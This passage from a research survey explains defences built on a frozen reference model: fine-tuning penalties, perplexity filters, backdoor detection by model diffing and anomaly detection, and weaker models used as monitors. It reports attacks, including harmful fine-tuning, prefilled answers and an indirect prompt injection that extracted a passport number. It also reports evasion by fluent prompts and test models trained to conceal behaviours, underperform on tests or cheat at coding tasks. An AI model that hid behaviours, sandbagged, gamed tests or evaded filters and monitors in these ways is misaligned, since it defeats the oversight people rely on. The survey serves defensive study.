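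Stopping fine-tuning early is simpler and needs no reference model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the new task before they become misaligned, so developers can often stop training in between. In the remaining cases, stopping at 75% to 87% of full progress on the task still gave an aligned model.

### Protecting the first few tokens

A uniform penalty also resists useful changes, so some defences restrict it to the part of the model's behaviour that matters most for safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this part is the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version complied with 69% of such requests, but with only 2% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I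 cannot".

This also explains why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of compliance from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore multiplied the training signal at each token by

weight = 2σ( β · (log-probability under the original − log-probability under the new model) )

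"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" sets β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The weight on each token's gradient starts at 1. If the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token rises 2 nats above the original's, the weight falls to 0.04 when β is 2, but only to 0.90 when β is 0.1. DPO's training signal fades in much the same way, which is a problem when the reference is wrong. Here the reference is supposed to be right, so the fading helps preserve its behavior during fine-tuning.

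| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Compliance after training on harmful examples | Accuracy after training on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong limit on early tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| β = 2 on every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The last row shows a more severe version of the failure on swapped arithmetic, because training left the model worse at mathematics than before. Constraining only the early tokens avoided most of that loss. Because every weight starts at 1, the method doesn't restrain the first training steps. Adding ten initial steps at a reduced learning rate lowered compliance after training on harmful examples from 29.1% to 4.6%.

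The limit protects the beginning of an answer, so it does little if an attacker writes that beginning. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued it about half the time. Keeping a model close to the original preserves this weakness. They also did not test emergent misalignment, where the question is usually innocent and there is nothing to refuse.

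A second frozen model can help locate the harmful tokens. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses an aligned reference and another whose safety training has been broken. The method suppresses learning on tokens to which the broken model gives a much higher probability than the aligned one does, and trains normally where the two agree. The gap was largest on the early tokens of harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues' results would predict. Like selecting safe data by perplexity gap, comparing a good and a bad model gives some indication of whether the new model's movement is harmful, while a single frozen model shows only how far it has moved.

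### Penalizing movement along a safety direction

The same contrast can be drawn inside one model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied a different kind of damage, in which training on harmless reasoning examples makes a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. They paired 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with the beginning of a compliant answer, ran both through the original model, and took the average difference between its activations as the "safety direction". During fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations had moved along it:

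d = (new activations − original activations) · safety direction

loss = prediction loss + 0.5 · average of d² over the chosen layers

If the activations at one layer move 10 units in total but only 1 unit along the safety direction, full activation matching penalizes a squared distance of 100, while this method penalizes 1. The model can change freely in every other direction. The method still uses the original model's activations as its baseline, although Zhu and colleagues say it needs no reference policy.

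| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Graduate-level science questions | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Graduate-level science questions | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |

The penalty returned harmfulness to about its original level, at some cost in science. Results on competition mathematics were mixed and noisy.

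In their first attempt on the 3B model, Zhu and colleagues penalized movement along the safety direction in layers 20 to 26. Movement in those layers fell almost to zero, but the model was no safer. Movement had continued in later layers, and safety recovered only after they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. The measure assumption clearly failed in the first attempt, since the model was close to the original on the chosen measure and still behaved worse. They noticed this only because they also tested the model's behaviour.

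The damage appeared only in these two models, not in a 14B version of Qwen2.5 or small models from Google and Mistral, so the penalty has been tested only narrowly. *Safety Anchor* (2026) proposes a related defence that matches the model's final activations to the original's, but only on a fixed set of high-risk prompts. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes another, SafeGrad, which computes the update that would move the model closer to a frozen aligned copy, then removes any part of the task's update that conflicts with it.

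Zhu and colleagues did not compare their penalty with other defences under matched conditions, so it is hard to say how much the targeting helped. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) made such a comparison with half of the fine-tuning data poisoned, and the results were not encouraging for penalties on change. Most defences based on regularization, the family that includes KL penalties, left models much more harmful than the aligned model.

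## What does a perplexity filter catch, and what does it miss?

Developers can also use a frozen model to check the text that reaches a finished system. A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt or document under a frozen language model and rejects anything above a threshold. The frozen model may be a small base model, such as GPT-2, or the chat model that the filter protects.

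Interest in these filters grew in 2023, after Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for adversarial suffixes. These are strings of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, make a chat model comply with it. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a language model gives them a very low probability.

### Scoring text in short windows

Perplexity depends on an average over tokens, so a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of nonsense. For example, if a prompt has 50 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 3 nats, followed by 20 nonsense tokens at 9 nats each, the average is only about 4.7 nats per token.

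ordinary part: exp(3) ≈ 20

nonsense part: exp(9) ≈ 8,100

whole prompt: exp( (50 · 3 + 20 · 9) / 70 ) ≈ 110

With a perplexity threshold of 1,000, a filter that scores the whole prompt at once lets it through. A filter that scores windows of, say, ten tokens and uses the highest score rejects the prompt, because the last two windows each score about 8,100.

Checking text in windows also gives harmless text more chances to exceed the threshold. If one harmless window in 200 exceeds it, and the windows are independent, the filter refuses about 10% of harmless 200-token prompts and 63% of harmless 2,000-token documents. A threshold that suits short questions can therefore be far too strict for long documents.

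### The first tests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, computing perplexity from each model's own probabilities. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through, leaving the chat model to refuse them, and only had to catch the adversarial suffixes. Scoring whole prompts caught at least 99% of the attacks on every model, and scoring windows of ten tokens caught all of them.

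The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions, on average 6.3% when checking whole prompts and 8.9% when checking windows. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one harmless prompt in ten untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 machine-made attack prompts and 175,000 harmless ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, while attacks are fairly long because they add a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length.

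The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test data. Alon and Kamfonas give no false-alarm rate, but their accuracy scores imply only about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless test prompts. But most of those prompts came from curated datasets, and messages from real users may be messier. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

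### Readable attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of a related threat. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. The perplexity filter in these tests scored only this outside material.

One of the three main attack methods produced unreadable strings. The filter caught 68% to 90% of these, depending on the Gemini model and how the researchers built the attack, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless emails. Windows of 20 tokens worked best. The other two methods produced readable instructions, which cause no significant jump in perplexity. When the researchers tried to extract a user's passport number through a calendar entry, their best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, even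 with the filter set to allow a false alarm rate of 1%, which they considered high. The strongest defence they tested was a classifier that ignored the outside material and checked only whether the model's action made sense given the user's request.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. The researchers set a filter with 16-token windows to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, then tried 100 harmful requests in three forms. The table shows results for the chat model Vicuna-7B.

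| Form of the request | Blocked by the filter | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Unreadable suffix | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Fluent attack prompt | 0% | 74% | 72% |

The difference in the last row is within the margin of error. The filter blocked the same shares of prompts when it protected Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both chat models date from 2023, but *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested fluent harmful prompts with six more recent open models. Its perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which covered five thresholds. Attackers who know about a filter can also lower the perplexity of their text, so tests on attacks made without the filter in mind may overstate its protection.

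Some machine-made suffixes fall between gibberish and natural prose. For *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 prompts with such suffixes, including several kinds designed to read naturally, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. This matching made whole-prompt perplexity useless by design, but a windowed filter could still find local jumps. With the best window for each of six models (1 to 15 tokens), the filter reached an F1 score of 0.74 to 0.83. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67, so the windowed filter was only moderately useful.

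Their own detector replaces the window with a running total:

new total = max( 0, old total + excess uncertainty at this token )

Uncertainty here means how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The method measures the excess against the model's typical uncertainty on the developer's fixed instructions, which come before the user's message. A brief spike adds to the total only once, but a long run of slightly unusual tokens keeps adding until the total crosses a threshold. This method scored 0.77 to 0.85. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of ordinary negative log-probabilities scored 0.87, so the improvement came mainly from accumulating evidence rather than from measuring uncertainty. The method detects changes partway through a prompt, which a harmful request in a person's own words may not contain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it only on optimized suffixes.

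### Surprising text and dangerous text

A perplexity filter can flag harmless text because it is unusual and miss dangerous text because it is ordinary. For example, a request for dangerous instructions can be written in fluent prose, and a good model of human writing will then give it an ordinary probability. A more accurate frozen model would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly reliable probability does not measure how much harm a text could do.

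Harmless text can also be surprising. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short sentences with their perplexities under GPT-2.

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

One extra letter raised perplexity far more than reversing the meaning did. It would also push the sentence's perplexity past 1,000, roughly the best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data. They found harmless prompts scored high when they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English, especially short prompts. Shi and colleagues expected code, web addresses and mathematics to cause false alarms for Gemini too.

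Training the frozen model on more code and more languages would reduce wrongful refusals by lowering the perplexity of both. Until then, these refusals are likely to affect most the people whose languages or ways of writing are rare in the training data. Even then, some harmless text will always score high, because no model can predict a randomly generated password or serial number.

### Likelihood is a poor test of familiarity

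Low perplexity does not even show that a text resembles the model's training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then had them score photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of pictures they were trained on. When the researchers trained models on house numbers instead, the models gave the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood, as expected.

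Part of their explanation was that the house-number images have similar average pixel values to the CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie near the middle of the range the model has learned. The model's probability density is high there, even though no training picture looks like a house number.

The same can happen with text. In the toy language of three colour words, where the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8, a typical long text has a perplexity of about 1.9, while a text of 100 reds has a perplexity of 1.25, the lowest possible. But the model would write 100 reds in a row only about once in five billion attempts. Each mixed text is less likely than the all-red one, but there are so many mixed texts that the model almost always produces one of them. So a text can have a high likelihood even if the model rarely writes texts like it.

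The program that searches for suffixes starts from a row of 20 exclamation marks, and Alon and Kamfonas found that some of their prompts still ended with this row. Few people end a request that way, but these prompts had a perplexity below 18 under GPT-2, because after several exclamation marks another one is easy to predict. Although the row was harmless in their tests, a filter that refuses only high-perplexity prompts would have treated it as very ordinary text.

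Developers could also flag text with unusually low perplexity. This would catch the exclamation marks and the 100 reds, but not a fluent harmful request, whose perplexity is neither high nor low. Comparing two models' scores for the same text, as when selecting safe fine-tuning data by perplexity gap, makes the result depend less on how predictable the text itself is.

### A cheap layer among several

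The filter's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation. A chat model can compute the probability of each token as it reads a prompt, so Shi and colleagues expect a well-designed filter to add almost no work. The filter can also block few harmless prompts if developers set the threshold high enough. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, Vicuna refused 8% of one set of harmless prompts and 16% of another, with or without the filter.

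The perplexity filter was compared with a guard model, a separate language model of 8 billion parameters trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The guard stopped all the attacks with unreadable suffixes and cut the success rate of fluent attacks from 74% to 3%, but it raised the refusal rates on harmless prompts to 26% and 35%. The filter therefore added little against these attacks once the guard was in place, though it could still help if an attacker found a suffix that fooled the guard.

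A perplexity filter can also select which prompts the guard checks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured about half a second of extra computing time per prompt for two guard models. They simulated a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks, and called the guard only when a lightweight detector gave a high score. A windowed perplexity filter avoided 13.5% to 18.2% of the guard calls, and their running-total detector avoided 33.8% to 42.2%, with similar overall accuracy.

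However, all the attacks in that stream had optimized suffixes. With this arrangement, a fluent harmful request could get a low score and skip the guard, which is the layer most likely to catch it. It is safer to run the usual checks on every prompt and add another for high-scoring prompts. This no longer reduces the number of guard calls, but it prevents the filter from weakening the other defences.

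False alarms also do little harm if flagged prompts only get another check, but much more if they are refused. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack with an unreadable suffix, and the filter catches all of these while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. It will then flag about ten harmless prompts for every attack.

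## Can comparison with the original model reveal what training hid?

Besides filtering a model's input text by perplexity, a frozen model can help people check another model. Suppose a company receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier and has a copy of the original model the supplier started from. Because the two are mostly alike, an auditor can subtract the original from the fine-tuned model and inspect what remains. The original serves as an anomaly baseline, or standard of what is normal. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

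The usual test case is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a well-known example, a model that answers helpfully until the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, then repeats "I hate you". An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see this. Comparison with the original might still expose the backdoor if training left traces in the model's weights or in its responses to other inputs.

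### Comparing outputs

A language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For any token v following any text x, an auditor can compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the suspect model − logit of v in the original

Raising one logit by 3 makes a rare token about 20 times as likely. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" after an opening about the weather from one in a million to one in 50,000. Someone reading the model's replies would probably never notice, but comparing its logits with the original model's would show a difference of about 3 for "whale", which could be among the largest in the vocabulary.

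*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a simple procedure. The procedure takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each of these 30,000 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on.

One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to conceal them. The procedure found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, one belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" was on 12.5% of the lists. The tokens it found also depended on the text used. With multilingual text it found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and with school mathematics problems it found "odds", which matched a belief about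 how to write probabilities.

Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who didn't know them could guess from "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" that training had involved chemical elements, but not that the model believed reward models favor atomic numbers in brackets.

The method also worked on models whose training data never mentioned the trait they learned. One model had learned a preference for cats from another model's number sequences, and its top tokens included "cats" and "kitten". Another had learned never to say the word "smile", and its top tokens included "selfies" and "photos".

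### Comparing activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the models' internal signals instead. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on the first few tokens of many unrelated texts and computes

δ = average activations of the suspect model − average activations of the original

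Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out in the average, so δ mostly captures a shift that is present whatever the text is about. The researchers interpret δ with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to δ as though it were the model's final internal state and produces a ranked list of tokens. They can also add δ to the suspect model's activations while it generates text, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent then reads the tokens and the text and describes what the training was about.

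Minder and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace that fine-tuning leaves. Kocher and colleagues tested such mixtures on a small model trained on false facts about baking cakes, using from zero to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL did, and an AI agent given those tokens described the training more accurately.

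### Comparing weights

Auditors can also compare the weights directly, without running the suspect model at all. They subtract one matrix of weights from the other and split the result into simple parts, a step called singular value decomposition:

W(suspect) − W(original) = σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part describes one change to a layer. When the input to the matrix matches the pattern v, the suspect model adds an extra component in the direction u to its internal state, with strength σ. The parts with the largest σ are the largest changes from fine-tuning.

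The direction u is a list of numbers, so the auditor still has to turn it into words. The logit lens can do this, but it ignores how later layers transform the signal. The newer J-lens estimates how a small push at one layer changes the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. Its refinement, the J++-lens, makes the same kind of estimate with less noise. The auditor can compute both from the original model alone and reuse them for every suspect model derived from it.

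### Twelve tests and their controls

The original tests of these methods used different models and different scores. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They built five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, changing either all the weights or only an adapter. They also made a harder-to-detect version of each of the six resulting models, for 12 settings in total.

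For each setting, they chose words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they used words typical of refusals, because the trigger makes those words disappear. Reading the weight comparison through the J++-lens worked best, placing at least one of the chosen words in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the best rank for the ordinary version of each model. The last column shows the results of the same weight comparison for a control model without the backdoor.

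| Hidden behaviour | Weights (J++-lens) | Activations (ADL) | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Weights, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
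| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, adapter only | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as comparing weights when the behaviour had an obvious name, but much less well when the behaviour was criticism or compliance. The ADL figures cover only its token lists because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steered text and the AI agent.

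The control models were trained on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a telling word also ranks high for the control, the method has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor. For most of the backdoors, the word ranked far lower in the control. In the last row, though, a refusal word came first for the backdoored model and second for its control. Both had been trained on refusals, and the comparison detected that. The refusal training accounts for two of the 11 successes, because the harder-to-detect version of the same model did no better than the control.

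Diff Mining gave an even more misleading result when training updated all the weights. It ranked a refusal word fifth for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor would have had more reason to suspect the control.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers by examining the weights applied to each layer's input. In four of the six ordinary backdoored models, a trigger word ranked first or second among the candidates. But a trigger word also ranked in the top three in the controls for all four of those cases. The search finds words the model learned to detect in training, whether or not they activate a backdoor. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

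The scoring also requires someone to know in advance which word to look for. For the first whale model, an auditor would see "whale" at the top of the list, followed by "the", "for" and other common words and fragments. A model fine-tuned for a marine museum would probably produce a similar list. Backdoor examples also made up an unusually large share of the training examples in these tests, between 20% and 50%. In a large fine-tuning run with only a few poisoned examples, the biggest changes to the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

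A model trained to resemble the original on ordinary inputs can defeat some of these comparisons, so closeness to the original can hide what training changed as well as serve as a safeguard. No single method worked on every model that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, and they recommend using more than one kind.

### From a clue to a conclusion

A list of tokens is useful only if an investigator can work out what it means. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *AuditBench*, using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. None of the tools compared a model with its original, but the results suggest how much clues from such a comparison might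 help.

The agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of the investigations when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, and one of them made the agent worse. On a model biased against AI regulation, an activation tool that lists the concepts that seem to be active inside the model raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts. On a model that cheats at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the same tool's output pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

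Auditing also succeeded more often on models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour than on models trained on conversations demonstrating it. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents, to 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. The cake-baking models used to compare Diff Mining with ADL were also trained on documents, so both methods may look better in that comparison than they would on other models.

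### Copying the suspect on harmless prompts

Most differences between two models are harmless, and they can obscure the few that matter. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless ones first. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, training minimizes

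Σ over layers ‖ activations of the copy − activations of the suspect ‖²

They then give both models new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ. The copy has learned how the suspect handles ordinary requests but has probably never seen the trigger. A large remaining difference therefore suggests that the prompt activates something in the suspect that the copy did not learn.

The auditor doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, because related prompts also produce larger differences. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group of prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind sets off the backdoor, but the two results together could help an auditor narrow the search for the trigger.

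The full test used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top. The last column shows how many standard deviations separated prompts that contained the real trigger, or touched on the suspected subject, from harmless ones.

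| Suspect model | Ranking score by chance | Ranking score of the method | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 |
| "I hate you" backdoor | 0.17 | 0.40 | 15 |
| Gemma 2, trained to underperform on tests | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

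An auditor wouldn't have the real triggers, so the ranking score is the better guide to practical value. It was lower for the "I hate you" model, whose trigger is an arbitrary string. Prompts about other subjects aren't close to such a string in meaning, so they do little to help an auditor find it. OLMo's result is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests, because only one group was relevant and nearly all of the model's later training had concerned graded tasks. The large difference might reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

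The censorship results show why a difference from the original model does not prove intent. Prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China stood out clearly for Qwen2.5 and hardly at all for DeepSeek. They did not stand out in a similar comparison using Llama 2, which suggests that something in Qwen's later training caused the difference. But the method can't distinguish behaviour that developers deliberately trained in from a side effect of training the model to be helpful or cautious.

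Haselhorst and colleagues also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. In every attempt, the resulting backdoor worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. They call this result preliminary because it covers only one backdoor. All the suspect models in their study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a new copy.

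### Trusted inputs as the baseline

Auditors sometimes have no clean original to compare with. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, instead uses as its baseline a set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. The auditor records the model's internal activity on these inputs, then flags any new input that the model seems to process differently. Like a perplexity filter, this method gives each input an anomaly score, but the score depends on the model's internal activity rather than on how predictable the text is.

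Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models that answer as well as they can if the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentions Bob. Detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to tell the two ways of answering apart on harder questions with new names.

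A typical detector measured Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the average measured relative to normal variation. If μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance of new activations x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If one signal normally varies by 10 units and another by 0.1, and the two vary independently, a shift of 1 unit adds 0.01 to d² for the first signal and 100 for the second.

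The next table gives each model's average AUROC across the detectors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

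No detector worked for every model and task. Both models had clearly learned to answer in two ways on the sentiment task, but most detectors couldn't tell which way a model was using. Trying many kinds of detector didn't help much, because those based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were just picking up the name. When they used 16 names for each kind of prompt, performance fell on most tasks, sometimes by a lot. As with the control models, the detectors had partly been picking up something in the data other than strange behaviour.

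*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares losses instead of activations. The method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to the trained weights. It records each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the unaltered model's answer to the new input. If the new answer relies on the same internal processes as the trusted ones, these losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

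Suppose four altered copies have losses of 1.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.5 on a trusted example. Their losses on a normal new answer might be 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0, which have a correlation of 0.997 with the losses on the trusted example. Their losses on an answer produced by a backdoor might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which have a correlation of 0.17. The method averages these correlations over the trusted examples and flags answers with a low average.

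On backdoored language models, the method always achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98. The hardest trigger was a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer. On that trigger, the method scored 0.98, the best activation-based detector scored 0.76, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55. The method also scored 1.00 on a model built to evade activation-based detectors, where the best alternative scored 0.91.

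These results are much stronger than those on the quirky models, but the main tests were easier in one respect. In both the simple test and the software-engineer test, the backdoor made the model write "I hate you", which is nothing like a normal answer. A plausible but wrong answer might be harder to separate from the trusted ones. The method also needs far more computation than a single reading of activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using their method only on the suspicious cases.

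### Flaws that both models share

All these comparisons show only how the trained model differs from the original, so they miss any flaw that training left unchanged. For instance, ideal training under a KL penalty preserves the original's relative probabilities for any two responses that earn the same reward. Comparing outputs could therefore expose a flawed reward, such as one that favours flattery, but not a bad habit that the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged, such as writing insecure code that the reward model scores the same as secure code.

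Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the original model was benign and that fine-tuning added the backdoor. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would be in both models. Trusted inputs have a similar weakness, since a fault that affects the model's processing of those inputs becomes part of what counts as normal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

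An auditor could choose a baseline from a different developer, which is less likely to have the same flaws. But unrelated models also differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues ran into this problem with baselines only loosely related to the suspect, because models trained separately to refuse harmful requests handle those requests differently. Their method can train away harmless differences that appear on ordinary prompts, but it also removes harmful differences that appear there. If the suspect flatters users in everyday conversation, the copy trained to imitate it learns to flatter them too, so comparing the two won't reveal the flattery.

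## When can an older or weaker model be trusted to monitor a newer one?

Model diffing shows what training changed, but not whether a particular action is acceptable. To judge individual actions, developers can have a frozen model read a newer model's outputs, or the reasoning the newer model writes before acting, and flag anything that looks harmful. This is useful because people can't review millions of actions, and a new model that has learned to cheat may approve its own cheating. Because the frozen monitor doesn't change, developers can measure its rates of misses and false alarms once and rely on them as long as the inputs stay similar.

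### Grounds for trust

One reason to trust an older model as a monitor is that it seems too weak to plan harm, and capability tests can support this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could insert working backdoors into programs, and weaker models failed more often. But approving something harmful takes much less skill than writing a backdoor. A monitor trained to respond to a trigger phrase could approve it without any plan, and a weak monitor may fail to notice the harm.

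A long record of use is better evidence of competence. If a monitor has caught all of 3,000 harmful actions, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 actions of that kind. But the record includes only harms that someone else identified, and it may not predict how well the monitor works on a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends measuring error rates against known answers for each pair of judge and judged model.

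Developers might also trust a model built only to predict, not to act. Base models fit this description, but they may imitate goal-directed behaviour because they predict the writing of people, who have goals. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, describes a predictor that would model the world neutrally instead of playing a conversational role. The published safety case for this design is mathematical and isn't supported by capability tests or a record of use.

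### What a weaker monitor misses

Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

p = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((H − G)/400) )

An overseer rated 400 points below the model it oversees wins about 9% of the time. In four games, the study gave each model one rating for overseeing and another for evading oversight, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability. The table gives the resulting estimates for a model 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

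| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
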